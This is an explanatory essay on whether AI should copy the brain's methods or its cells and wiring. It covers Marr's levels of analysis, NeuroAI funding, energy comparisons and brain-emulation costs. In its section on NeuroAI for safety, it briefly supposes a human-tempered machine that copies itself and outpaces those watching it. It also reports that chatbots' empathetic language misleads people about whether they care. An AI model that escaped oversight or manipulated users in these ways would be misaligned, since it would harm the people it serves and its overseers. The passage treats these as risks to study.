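# Whether neuroscience can serve as a template for building artificial minds, and the circularity objection

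## What it means to model a machine mind on the brain

Artificial intelligence researchers have drawn on the study of the brain since the field began, but they have never agreed on how much they should. In February 2012, *Nature* marked the centenary of the birth of Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computing, by asking four scientists and entrepreneurs whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. It published their replies as *Turing centenary* (2012). Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered that AI researchers should find out which algorithms the brain uses and take ideas from them. Dennis Bray, a Cambridge physiologist, thought silicon was suited to building ever more capable machines but not to reproducing a human brain. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist and co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, replied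 that a computer's vast memory and speed favour methods quite unlike the brain's. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected that researchers had modelled brains and computers on each other and so missed the insights that new models would bring.

The four were answering slightly different questions. To "model" a machine on the brain can mean anything from borrowing a rough idea to growing nerve cells in a dish, and "machine intelligence" can mean a machine that does useful work, one that works the way people do, or one with a mind. Bray said plainly that his answer depends on what one wants. It therefore helps to know first what there is to copy from the brain and then what the copy is for.

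### The neuron and the artificial unit

A neuron is a living cell that collects signals from other cells and sometimes sends one on. Neighbouring cells release molecules called neurotransmitters, which the neuron receives on its branching dendrites. Some make the cell more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. If the stimulation is strong enough, an electrical pulse travels down a long fibre called the axon and triggers the release of neurotransmitters at the synapses, where the neuron meets the next cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025).

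An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change in training, and each unit keeps only the outline of a neuron. In the standard form that Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, lay out, the unit multiplies every input by a number (its weight), adds the products together with one further number (the bias), and puts the total through a nonlinear function f. For three inputs:

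y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, the weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and the bias −0.5. The products are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 1.2, and adding the bias gives 0.7. A common choice for f leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the first input drops to 0, the total drops to −0.1 and the output is 0. The negative weight acts roughly like an inhibitory synapse, and the bias roughly like a firing threshold. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be algebraically equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so adding layers would not expand what the network can compute.

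Training changes the weights and biases but not the network's layout or the function f, which the designer chooses beforehand. The weights start at random values. The program compares the output with the correct answer and shifts each weight slightly to shrink the error. For the unit above, the shift is a small step size times the error times the input on that connection. If the correct answer was 1, the error is 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, the three weights rise by 0.03, 0.015 and 0.06 and the bias by 0.03, and the same inputs now give 0.8875. Training a large model takes an enormous number of such steps.

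In a network with many layers, the program also has to work out how much each early weight contributed to an error in the output. Backpropagation does this by passing error information backwards through the network. Yang and Wang note that neuroscientists consider the exact version unrealistic for a brain, because adjusting one connection requires precise information about the strengths of connections further downstream.

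The unit leaves out much more than that. Real neurons come in many types, and the timing of their signals matters. Slow-acting chemicals called neuromodulators alter the behaviour of whole circuits over seconds to minutes, and a standard network has nothing that corresponds to them. Quanta Magazine reports that it takes five to eight layers of artificial units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. That figure is weak evidence against artificial networks. If a few layers of simple units can stand in for a neuron, then their simplicity makes networks less efficient, but it may or may not have other drawbacks. Whether an omission matters depends on the model's purpose, so counting omissions does not show how serious they are.

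### Marr's levels and the degrees of copying

In "The Philosophy and the Approach", the first chapter of *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which we must understand any device that processes information, and explained them with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that two separate piles cost the same as one big pile, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together, those expectations define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the device does it, including which symbols stand for the numbers and which procedure works on the symbols. A register might use ordinary digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. Roman numerals would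 make the same job much harder. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, such as cogs or transistors. A child with a pencil may be following exactly the same procedure as the register in a very different material.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that the levels are different kinds of analysis of one mechanism. They are not physical scales, with the whole brain at the top and the cell at the bottom. Their names are a little misleading, since the "computational" level leaves out how the computing happens. Bechtel and Shagrir also stress that explaining the "why" in the computational level requires looking outside the mechanism, to the environment in which it has to succeed.

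*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to assess consciousness in AI, explains how the levels of description are related. The physical details of an adding machine determine its procedure, and the procedure determines what it computes. The reverse is not true, because many procedures can add and many materials can run each of them. This is multiple realisability, the thesis that different mechanisms or materials can carry out the same function. Chandaria and colleagues also give a warning that enthusiasts tend to overlook, which is that a function that can run on several materials, as adding can on brass and silicon, may not run on every material.

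Marr began with the brain's wiring, publishing a theory in 1969 of how the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, could store learned movements. He came to think that even if the theory was true, it was disappointing, because it would not help someone program a mechanical arm. Studying perception through neurons alone, he wrote, was like "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". This is a serious warning to anyone who hopes to derive a design from anatomy, but it does not rule out copying the brain without understanding it. If the physical details determine the procedure, a complete enough copy would run the right procedure even if nobody could say what it was.

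The levels rank the ways of copying the brain by depth. The shallowest is loose inspiration, where a designer takes an idea from neuroscience and then does whatever works. The artificial unit came about this way, and Yang and Wang reserve the term "artificial neural networks" for models whose biological justification is not the main concern. Some AI work borrows even less, and *Bridging Minds and Machines* (2025), a survey of AI and cognitive science, has a grade for work that mentions concepts from cognitive science without building them into the method.

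Copying procedures, which Hassabis had in mind in 2012, goes further and works at Marr's algorithmic level. Image-recognition networks come close to this, because they detect edges first and then assemble them into shapes and then faces. This is a simplified version of the sequence that neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. Copying circuits means reproducing which cells connect to which, and how strongly. Its most extreme form is brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain's neurons and connections closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Copying the living material goes deepest. Quanta Magazine reports that Mattia Gazzola's team at the University of Illinois attaches biological neurons to artificial components, hoping to gain abilities that software lacks.

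Marr's 1982 scheme groups circuits and cells together under implementation. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), has four levels and separates the mechanism from the hardware that realises it. The older scheme is more useful here because an emulation on an ordinary chip copies the brain's mechanism in software but not its hardware.

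Some work is hard to place on either side of that border. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University takes features of brain chemistry, such as the signals that neuromodulators carry, and writes equivalents of them into algorithms with no chemistry involved. People who would copy circuits and people who would copy cells disagree largely over whether such a translation loses anything important. Ramaswamy also warns that each added layer of biological detail takes more computing power and energy, and says that researchers have to find how much detail is useful enough to justify this. Cronin (2014), in *It works like the brain. So?*, wrote more generally that a system can resemble the brain in many ways and only a fraction of them will prove important, which leaves open the question of what they are important for.

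### Performing well, working as people do, having a mind

Edward Feigenbaum, an early AI researcher, divided his field into two camps, as quoted in *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence* (2020). One wanted precise psychological theories of human thinking, and the other wanted intelligent behaviour from machines by whatever process would produce it. People still blur this distinction. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, separates scientists from technologists along similar lines, but describes the scientists' goal as a system that can handle a wide range of tasks, "in other words" one that thinks like a human. Those are different goals, because a machine might handle every task a person can without thinking like one.

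A machine's mistakes can show whether it works as people do because, as Marr observed, different algorithms break down in different ways when pushed to their limits. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. When researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. People who can count to 30 do not have this trouble with 29. GPT-4 probably does because it learned by predicting the next word in human writing, where 30 appears more often. Newer models may well get this right, but the example shows that a machine can reach a correct answer by a different procedure from the one people use.

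Other mistakes resemble human ones. For example, GPT-4's probability estimates broke the rules of probability theory in much the same pattern as people's do. This is some evidence of a shared procedure, but not strong evidence, because a model trained on human text could learn the pattern of human errors without the process that produces them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more firmly that most current AI systems match human outputs through different internal mechanisms.

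How good a template the brain is depends heavily on which of these goals one has. If the goal is a machine that works as people do, the brain is the standard by definition, and the machine should reproduce its errors. A program that forgot to carry as often as a seven-year-old does would be an excellent model of the child's arithmetic but useless for accounting. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observe that cognitive scientists treat human bias as evidence about how the mind works, while engineers treat it as a fault to correct.

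If the goal is only a machine that performs well, using the brain as a template needs justification. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, 2017) calls the brain the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. That is a good reason to study the brain, but it doesn't guarantee that the brain's design is the best one. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, relates all the words of a text to one another. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as surprisingly powerful and un-brain-like, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time. Their units still derive from a simplified model of the neuron, so the brain loosely inspired them, but closer copying seems not to have been needed to reach this level of performance.

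An accurate model of thinking might contain nothing that thinks, just as an accurate weather model isn't wet. The philosopher John Searle introduced the usual terms for this issue: "weak AI" treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, while "strong AI" holds that a computer with the right program literally has one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle rejected strong AI because he believed that brains cause minds and that rules for handling symbols do not give those symbols meaning.

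Marr's levels help to locate this dispute, at least where it concerns consciousness. Some theorists hold that consciousness depends on the procedure. If they are right, copying the procedure could be enough. Others look to the physical causal structure of the hardware, the workings of a living body, or the body's interactions with its surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues split Marr's implementation level into those three for this reason. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the credence that a model has the capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the starting assumptions. They caution that the spread shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not a measured range. Still, it means that someone who wants to build a machine with a mind cannot yet say which of these features it must copy. If a living body is required, a flawless software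 emulation could behave exactly like a person without being conscious.

Hassabis and Bray did not necessarily disagree in 2012. Hassabis wanted algorithms that would advance AI, while Bray had doubts about reproducing a brain together with its sense of self. The two goals may still coincide in practice. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that the features general intelligence needs overlap with those that many theories tie to consciousness, but they call this the most speculative part of their work, and it is not a safe assumption when judging a particular machine.

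### Where moral judgment comes in

A moral judgment is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required, made in response to morally relevant features such as the harm it does or the promise it breaks. Moral faculties are the human capacities that produce such verdicts, including empathy, guilt and reasoning about harm. The question of whether neuroscience can serve as a template for artificial minds applies to these faculties because, as far as anyone knows, human brains produce them. Bray listed emotions and motivation among the things that brains give rise to and that no one knew how to reproduce in a machine. If moral judgment depends on those, a machine designed without regard to the brain might lack something it needs to judge morally, however well it performed at other tasks.

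The workshop proceedings raise a parallel question about whether a machine can have the benefits of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, without the rest of the human condition. With guilt or empathy, the answer again depends on the goal. Good performance is enough for a hospital that wants sound advice on which patient to treat first, but a machine would need a mind for its apology to be sincere.

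Morality is also a harder case than the cash register in one respect. Only addition meets the shoppers' expectations, so anyone can check the total without considering how the machine reached it. But there is no agreed list of conditions that only the correct moral verdict meets. When people cannot settle whether a verdict is right, they often ask what moved the judge to give it, which is a question about the judge's faculties.

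## The case for copying the brain's methods

Many researchers who look to the brain want to copy its methods, not its material. In terms of Marr's levels, they study what the brain computes and by what procedure, and they are happy to run the result on ordinary chips. In 2012, Hassabis complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms, even though they could now study it with tools that Turing never had, such as brain scanning and optogenetics, which lets experimenters switch chosen nerve cells on and off with light. Five years later, he and three colleagues at DeepMind set out the case in more detail.

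### An argument about where to search

Proponents of copying the brain's methods argue that trying machine designs at random would almost certainly fail, because there are a vast number of possible designs and probably very few would produce human-level general intelligence. The human brain is the only design known to work, so they think it makes sense to study it and look for similar designs.

Studying the brain could help engineers in two ways. The first is inspiration, where neuroscientists find a mechanism and engineers turn it into an algorithm. Hassabis's examples in 2012 included grid cells, which help an animal keep track of where it is. The second is validation, where neuroscientists discover that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have. The 2017 review treats such a discovery as strong support for including the algorithm in a general intelligence. It gives engineers a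 reason to keep working on the algorithm even if it has performed disappointingly so far. Validation mostly helps engineers decide where to direct their effort, which is useful in a field where most ideas fail.

Hassabis and his colleagues call biological plausibility a guide, not a strict requirement, and say that for an engineer "what works is ultimately all that matters". They distinguish their approach from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits in detail. On their view, an engineer can use backpropagation, which brains probably cannot run, and still look to the brain for ideas about memory.

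A hypothetical example shows how much the search argument assumes. Suppose 100 of 100 million possible designs would work, so a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A finding about the brain narrows the search to the one million designs that share some feature with it. If ten of those designs work, the odds improve tenfold. If only the brain's own design works, the odds don't change. The brain's existence guarantees only one working design in that group. Any improvement in the odds depends on whether the features people have noticed in the brain are the ones that make it intelligent, and the main evidence for that is how well past borrowings have worked, which is disputed. Engineers also keep what works and vary it rather than guessing at random, so their odds without the brain are better than the argument assumes.

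It is also unclear from the brain's existence which features an intelligent system needs. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, point out that every agent people agree is intelligent has a body, and they hypothesise that general intelligence requires one. But all of those agents also have blood, and with so few examples, all related by evolution, it is hard to tell which shared features are essential and which are incidental. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, say that the brain may not be the ceiling of intelligence but is the only example everyone accepts, and so is a natural reference point for evaluating models. That supports comparing models with the brain, which is a weaker claim than saying they should copy its design.

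Validation has its own weakness, as Shashua's 2012 reply to the same question illustrates. Signals in the brain travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly than signals in a modern processor, and he thought the brain made up for this with many layers working in parallel. A computer can often use brute force instead. The brain might therefore use an algorithm because it suits slow components, in which case finding it there is no reason to run it on fast ones. Shashua doubted how directly the brain's methods would transfer, but he still thought that an intimate understanding of its algorithms would let AI advance "in leaps and bounds".

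Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey sympathetic to borrowing from the brain, acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to build findings from neuroscience into AI, and suggests that the failures often reflect gaps in our understanding of the brain. That may well be true, but if we treat successes as evidence that the brain is a good guide and blame failures only on our knowledge of it, no result could count against using the brain as a guide. Copying some features of the brain also seems to make little difference to performance. Neurons generally either excite their neighbours or inhibit them, a rule called Dale's principle, while an artificial unit can have positive and negative connections at once. Etter reports that networks that obey the rule can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that the inhibition keeps the excitatory signals in a standard range.

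### Three things that current AI does badly

The more recent case relies less on the rarity of good designs than on particular weaknesses of current systems. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) called for large investment in NeuroAI, which is research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to study the brain. The US National Science Foundation convened a workshop of about seventy participants in August 2025, which led to a more specific version of the case. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) name three gaps that they think bigger models alone are unlikely to close: interacting with the physical world, learning robustly, and using energy and data efficiently. Both papers also appeal for funding that would go to the writers' own field, so each gap is worth checking separately.

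In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily do things people find hard, such as chess and calculus, but had extraordinary difficulty walking or catching a ball. The 2026 paper claims that this still holds, since AI can pass a medical licensing exam but no machine can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The 2022 paper's explanation is that abstract thought evolved recently and depends on skills of perception and movement that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. If so, most of the work towards general AI lies in matching an animal, and the remaining step to a human is much smaller. Zador and colleagues therefore proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if nobody could distinguish its dam-building and other behaviour from a real beaver's.

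Language models don't fit this ordering well. According to the 2026 paper itself, they now solve open problems in mathematics, though no machine could yet clear a dinner table and wash the dishes when they began doing so. Evidently, a machine can reason abstractly without first having a beaver's skills. A supporter of the ordering could answer that the models learned from text written by people who had those skills, and so acquired the results second-hand. That may be right, but it would still mean that engineers can skip a stage that evolution had to go through.

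The paper offers two principles for closing the physical gap. One is to design the body and controller together. An animal's body does part of the controlling. Its tendons store and release energy as it moves, so the nervous system has less to command. Its retina detects edges and motion and compresses its output by orders of magnitude before anything reaches the brain. Most robots have rigid bodies because those are easier to model mathematically, and separate teams usually design the hardware and the control software. The software then has to compute adjustments that a better body would make by itself.

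The other principle is prediction through interaction. According to the theory of predictive coding, each level of the brain's sensory system predicts the signal it will receive and passes upward only the error. If a level predicts a brightness of 10 and receives 12, it passes on 2 and adjusts its prediction. A robot could learn in a similar way by predicting what will happen when it pushes a cup, pushing it, and correcting the prediction. Zador and colleagues contrast this with a language model, which learns the word "heavy" from the words that appear around it in text, whereas a child has spent months lifting things before hearing the word. They concede that the direct evidence for predictive coding in the brain is contested. This may not matter to an engineer, since a robot that learns well by prediction is useful whatever the cortex does. But in that case the brain has only suggested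 the method, and the justification for using it is the robot's performance.

Engineers have made progress on the physical gap without new neuroscience. Zador and colleagues themselves report that legged robots now transfer learned walking to natural terrain and that drones race at champion level with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Early work on reinforcement learning drew on research into animal behaviour, so supporters can claim some of the credit, but that borrowing is decades old. These successes are narrow, and neither machine can do a task like cooking, but they suggest that engineers can close part of the gap with existing methods.

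### Learning after training ends

Most AI systems stop learning when their training ends. A doctor keeps learning from patients, but a program that reads medical scans can become less accurate when a hospital with different scanners starts using it, and it cannot correct itself. Training it on new scans can degrade what it learned before.

The brain seems to keep new memories from overwriting old ones by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, records an episode after one or a few exposures and stores it in a pattern that overlaps little with others, which protects older memories. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent episodes and the neocortex gradually absorbs them. Zador and colleagues want AI systems to have separate fast and slow memories too.

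They also want an equivalent of the brain's neuromodulators. One of these, dopamine, signals that a reward was better or worse than expected, and another, noradrenaline, signals novelty. Both affect whether connections change and by how much. A crude version would multiply each weight's usual shift in training by a further number m:

change in weight = m × step size × error × input

Suppose a weight would ordinarily change by 0.03. If the situation is new and important, the multiplier m might be 3, and the weight changes by 0.09. If the network should preserve what it has learned, m might be 0, and the weight doesn't change. Real neuromodulators act differently in different brain regions and interact in ways that neuroscientists are only beginning to understand, so a single multiplier is a very rough approximation.

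One proposal for making machines less brittle is modeled on the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when their head turns. The reflex acts within about 10 milliseconds, far too fast for the cortex to be involved. New glasses make it slightly wrong. The cerebellum detects that the image is slipping across the retina and recalibrates the reflex over hours or days, and the corrected setting then moves into the fast circuit. A robot built this way would have fast lower layers with mathematically proven safety limits and slower upper layers that learn. If the upper layers failed in an unfamiliar situation, the lower ones would still stop the robot's arm from hitting someone.

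Engineers have responded to the learning gap by lengthening the context window, the text a language model can take into account at once, from thousands to millions of word fragments, and by letting models look things up in documents and databases. Zador and colleagues call these workarounds because the model's weights stay the same and the window empties between sessions. Whether that is a serious objection depends on the job. An assistant that has to remember last week's meeting needs only the minutes, but one that has to become a better surgeon over several years probably needs to change more deeply, and looking things up seems a poor substitute for that.

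The gap has also narrowed since supporters first described it. In 2022, Zador and colleagues wrote that AI systems often struggled with novel situations and that language models had trouble with causal reasoning and physical common sense. By 2026, Zador and colleagues described the best language models as impressively robust within language and said that models for images and audio were becoming more robust too. They took their examples of brittleness from self-driving cars, robots and factory monitoring, and they think scaling current approaches may well bring further gains. A critic can reasonably ask why solving the remaining problems should require neuroscience when solving the earlier ones apparently did not. The best answer is that the remaining problems are different in kind, because a car or a robot has to act in real time and cannot undo its mistakes.

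### What twenty watts buys

The most frequently quoted comparison is of energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours, according to the 2026 paper. Watts are a rate and watt-hours are an amount, so comparing the two figures requires a conversion. At 20 watts, a brain uses 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 175 a year. Flourish, a startup that develops brain-inspired AI, says a server-grade graphics card, the usual chip for AI work, uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That would be roughly 600 watts.

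| What uses the energy | Amount | Equivalent in brains |
|---|---|---|
| One server graphics card | about 600 watts | 30 brains |
| Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | over 1,000 megawatt-hours | one brain for about 5,700 years |
| Training a recent leading model | about 50,000 megawatt-hours | one brain for about 285,000 years |
| A cluster doing that training in 100 days | about 21 megawatts | about a million brains |

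The 100 days in the last row are an assumption, and a longer run would draw less power at any moment.

Some of the difference comes from the hardware. Ordinary chips keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. In the brain, the same synapses and neurons store information and compute with it. Language models also use billions of weights at every step, whatever the input, while most neurons are silent at any moment. Firing takes a neuron several orders of magnitude more energy than staying silent, and a typical cortical cell may fire less than once a second. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, imitate this by computing only when a signal arrives. They save a lot of energy on tasks where signals are few, but today's models were designed for the opposite conditions, so the savings depend on new algorithms as well as new chips.

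This is in tension with the idea of copying the brain's methods but not its material. Sparse signalling is a method, but storing and computing in the same place is a property of the hardware. Hassabis and his colleagues explicitly distinguish their approach from neuromorphic computing, so anyone convinced by the energy argument may have to copy more of the brain than Hassabis and his colleagues proposed.

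The table also leaves out several things. Many people can use a model after it is trained once, while each brain serves one person. If 100 million people use a model that took 50 gigawatt-hours to train, each person's share is half a kilowatt-hour, about what a brain uses in a day. Running the model takes more energy. A brain also needs a body, and a person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts in all, compared with 20 for the brain alone. A newborn brain doesn't start from random connections either, because evolution shaped its wiring over hundreds of millions of years, and the table doesn't count the energy that took. Most importantly, a card and a brain do different work, so a fair comparison would measure the energy each needs for the same task.

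The argument is much stronger for machines such as household robots and hearing aids, which run on batteries and cannot spread their costs across many users. An efficient design would matter there however cheaply a data centre can serve millions of people. The difference in how much data brains and machines need is also harder to explain away. A child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, while a language model needs a large part of the internet. Evolution gave the child a head start, but that did not include labelled photographs of dogs.

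### Who is paying for it in 2026

Flourish is a large private investment in these ideas. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier co-founded a company making wristbands that read hand gestures, started it in 2025. Wired reported on 4 June 2026 that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth coming from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE. The company plans to set up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many scientists believe play a key role in processing information. It hopes to cut a graphics card's energy use to less than a tenth. By the company's own figures, that would be less than 60 watts, or up to three times what a brain uses.

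So far these are aims. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years and plans to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then, but the coverage describes no working model and no measured saving. The investment is not much independent evidence either, because Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that one of the two main investors would be Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner.

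The bet could still be sensible even if it is unlikely to succeed. Zador and colleagues say that industry now invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, nearly all of it in transformers running on the same kind of hardware. Flourish's round is a quarter of one percent of even $200 billion, which is a small amount to spend on an alternative in case progress with transformers stalls. But this argument supports trying alternatives in general. It applies equally to Cartesia, another startup, which is building models on mathematics that engineers first developed for space navigation.

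### Would a machine with the brain's methods be safer?

Another reason to copy the brain is safety rather than performance. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that humans cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly hurting themselves, grasp what others mean beyond their literal words, and cooperate. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and how it learns. If researchers understood which parts were responsible, they might build them into machines. The resulting systems would also have a kind of intelligence that people have long experience of dealing with.

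Mineault and colleagues make some quite specific proposals. One addresses how image changes that a person would hardly notice can fool a vision program. Researchers would record activity in an animal's visual system, train a network to reproduce the recordings, work out what makes the copy hard to fool, and use that in AI. Another proposal is to infer the goals of the brain's learning from brain data and behaviour, so that engineers could give a machine similar goals instead of trying to write them down. They say that many such ideas are at an early stage and exist mainly in white papers, blog posts and short talks.

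An obvious objection, which Mineault and colleagues raise themselves, is that humans are not particularly safe. People wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce all this. Copying an exemplary person would not solve the problem, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend copying only the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation.

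Copying selectively requires knowing which parts to take, and they admit elsewhere that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical for safety. The good and bad parts may also be inseparable. The loyalty that makes people cooperate within a group may also set them against outsiders, in which case nobody could copy the cooperation without the hostility. Much of human safety also depends on people's circumstances. Most people are roughly as powerful as their neighbours and are restrained by laws and the threat of losing their friends. A machine with a human temperament that could copy itself and work much faster than anyone watching it would face few of those restraints.

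Familiarity may not help as much as Mineault and colleagues hope. Zador and colleagues warn that a chatbot's empathetic language can already fool people into thinking it cares about them, and a machine that resembled people more closely might mislead them more. To understand what happens inside an artificial network, engineers can read every weight and rerun the network as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. Neuroscientists' methods for studying brains can also help, and Mineault and colleagues recommend using them on AI systems. But those methods work on networks that were never meant to resemble a brain, so this part of the case supports hiring neuroscientists more than copying the brain.

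## The case for copying the brain's cells and wiring

Engineers who borrow the brain's methods must first understand them. Some researchers hope to skip that step by copying the brain's cells and wiring in full. Supporters of this approach agree that the details matter but disagree about what the copy should be made of. Advocates of brain emulation would reproduce the details in software, while Bray, the physiologist who answered *Nature*'s question in 2012, suspected that a mind like ours needs components like living cells.

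### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also reproduces the causal steps inside the brain that lead to those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one.

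To make an emulation, researchers first record the living brain's activity, because a wiring map doesn't show how the cells behave. They then preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Next, modellers write equations for the neurons and connections and adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings. Finally, they give the model a real or virtual body so that it can receive sensory input and produce movement.

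The recording step is the hardest to scale up. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about a million neurons, or 1%, in mice. Mapping is easier to scale because preserved tissue, unlike a living brain, can sit under a microscope for years. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to arrive long before matching recordings do. Modellers would have to infer how most human neurons behave from their structure and molecules, and nobody has shown that this works.

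Emulation doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it does require knowing roughly what to leave out. In 2009, after IBM researchers announced a "cat-scale" brain simulation, The New Atlantis published an analysis pointing out that nobody knew whether small inaccuracies in each simulated neuron would cancel out as noise or add up to wildly different behaviour. Sixteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list this among the field's central unsolved problems. Even a perfect copy would not explain the mind, according to the analysis, just as Newton might not have found his laws in a perfect simulation of a falling apple. Someone who only wants a working copy can do without that explanation, unless the copy fails and someone has to find out why.

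### The size of the job

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has between 1,000 and 10,000 connections, and the strength of a connection takes one byte to store, the strengths alone take 86 to 860 terabytes. The model also has to record which neuron each connection leads to, which takes about five more bytes per connection. Bray notes that a synapse contains hundreds of different proteins, so the last row of the table adds one byte per synapse for the amount of each of 300 proteins.

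| What the model stores for each connection | With 1,000 connections per neuron | With 10,000 connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Strength (1 byte) | 86 terabytes | 860 terabytes |
| Strength and destination (6 bytes) | 516 terabytes | 5,160 terabytes |
| Strength, destination and 300 proteins (306 bytes) | about 26,000 terabytes | about 263,000 terabytes |

Computers can already handle the simpler versions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of working memory. At that rate, a human brain would need roughly 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, which would fit on about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest graphics processors they mention. Moving signals between that many processors fast enough would be harder than storing the data. Researchers have simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer,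 according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. But the modellers used general databases of cell types and connections. They couldn't have copied one mouse's cortex synapse by synapse, because the largest such map covers a single cubic millimetre.

Images of a human brain would take up far more space than the model. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, they would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, or around 16 to 22 million terabytes with the best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues report. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue so far covers about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully corrected only 104 of its neurons.

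The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original roundworm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by a co-author of the 2025 report, argues that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 a neuron. A 2023 estimate for the Wellcome Trust had put the proofreading alone for a mouse brain at $7–21 billion. At $1.40 a neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. The real figure would probably be higher because human neurons are larger and harder to trace, and the $1.40 is an advocate's forecast that no project has yet achieved. The co-author expects a human emulation within decades. He once hoped that emulations would help give AI human values, but is now less sure because AI is developing so fast.

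### What the fly's wiring predicts

The strongest evidence that wiring carries a lot of the information comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of the adult fly's central brain from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They used the same simple equations for every neuron. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts, and changes each millisecond by approximately:

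change in v = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

Here g is the input from other neurons. When a neuron fires, it raises g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse in each neuron it excites, and lowers g by the same amount per synapse in each neuron it inhibits. The input then fades over a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues were free to choose only the 0.275. They took the other numbers from earlier research, the wiring map, and predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

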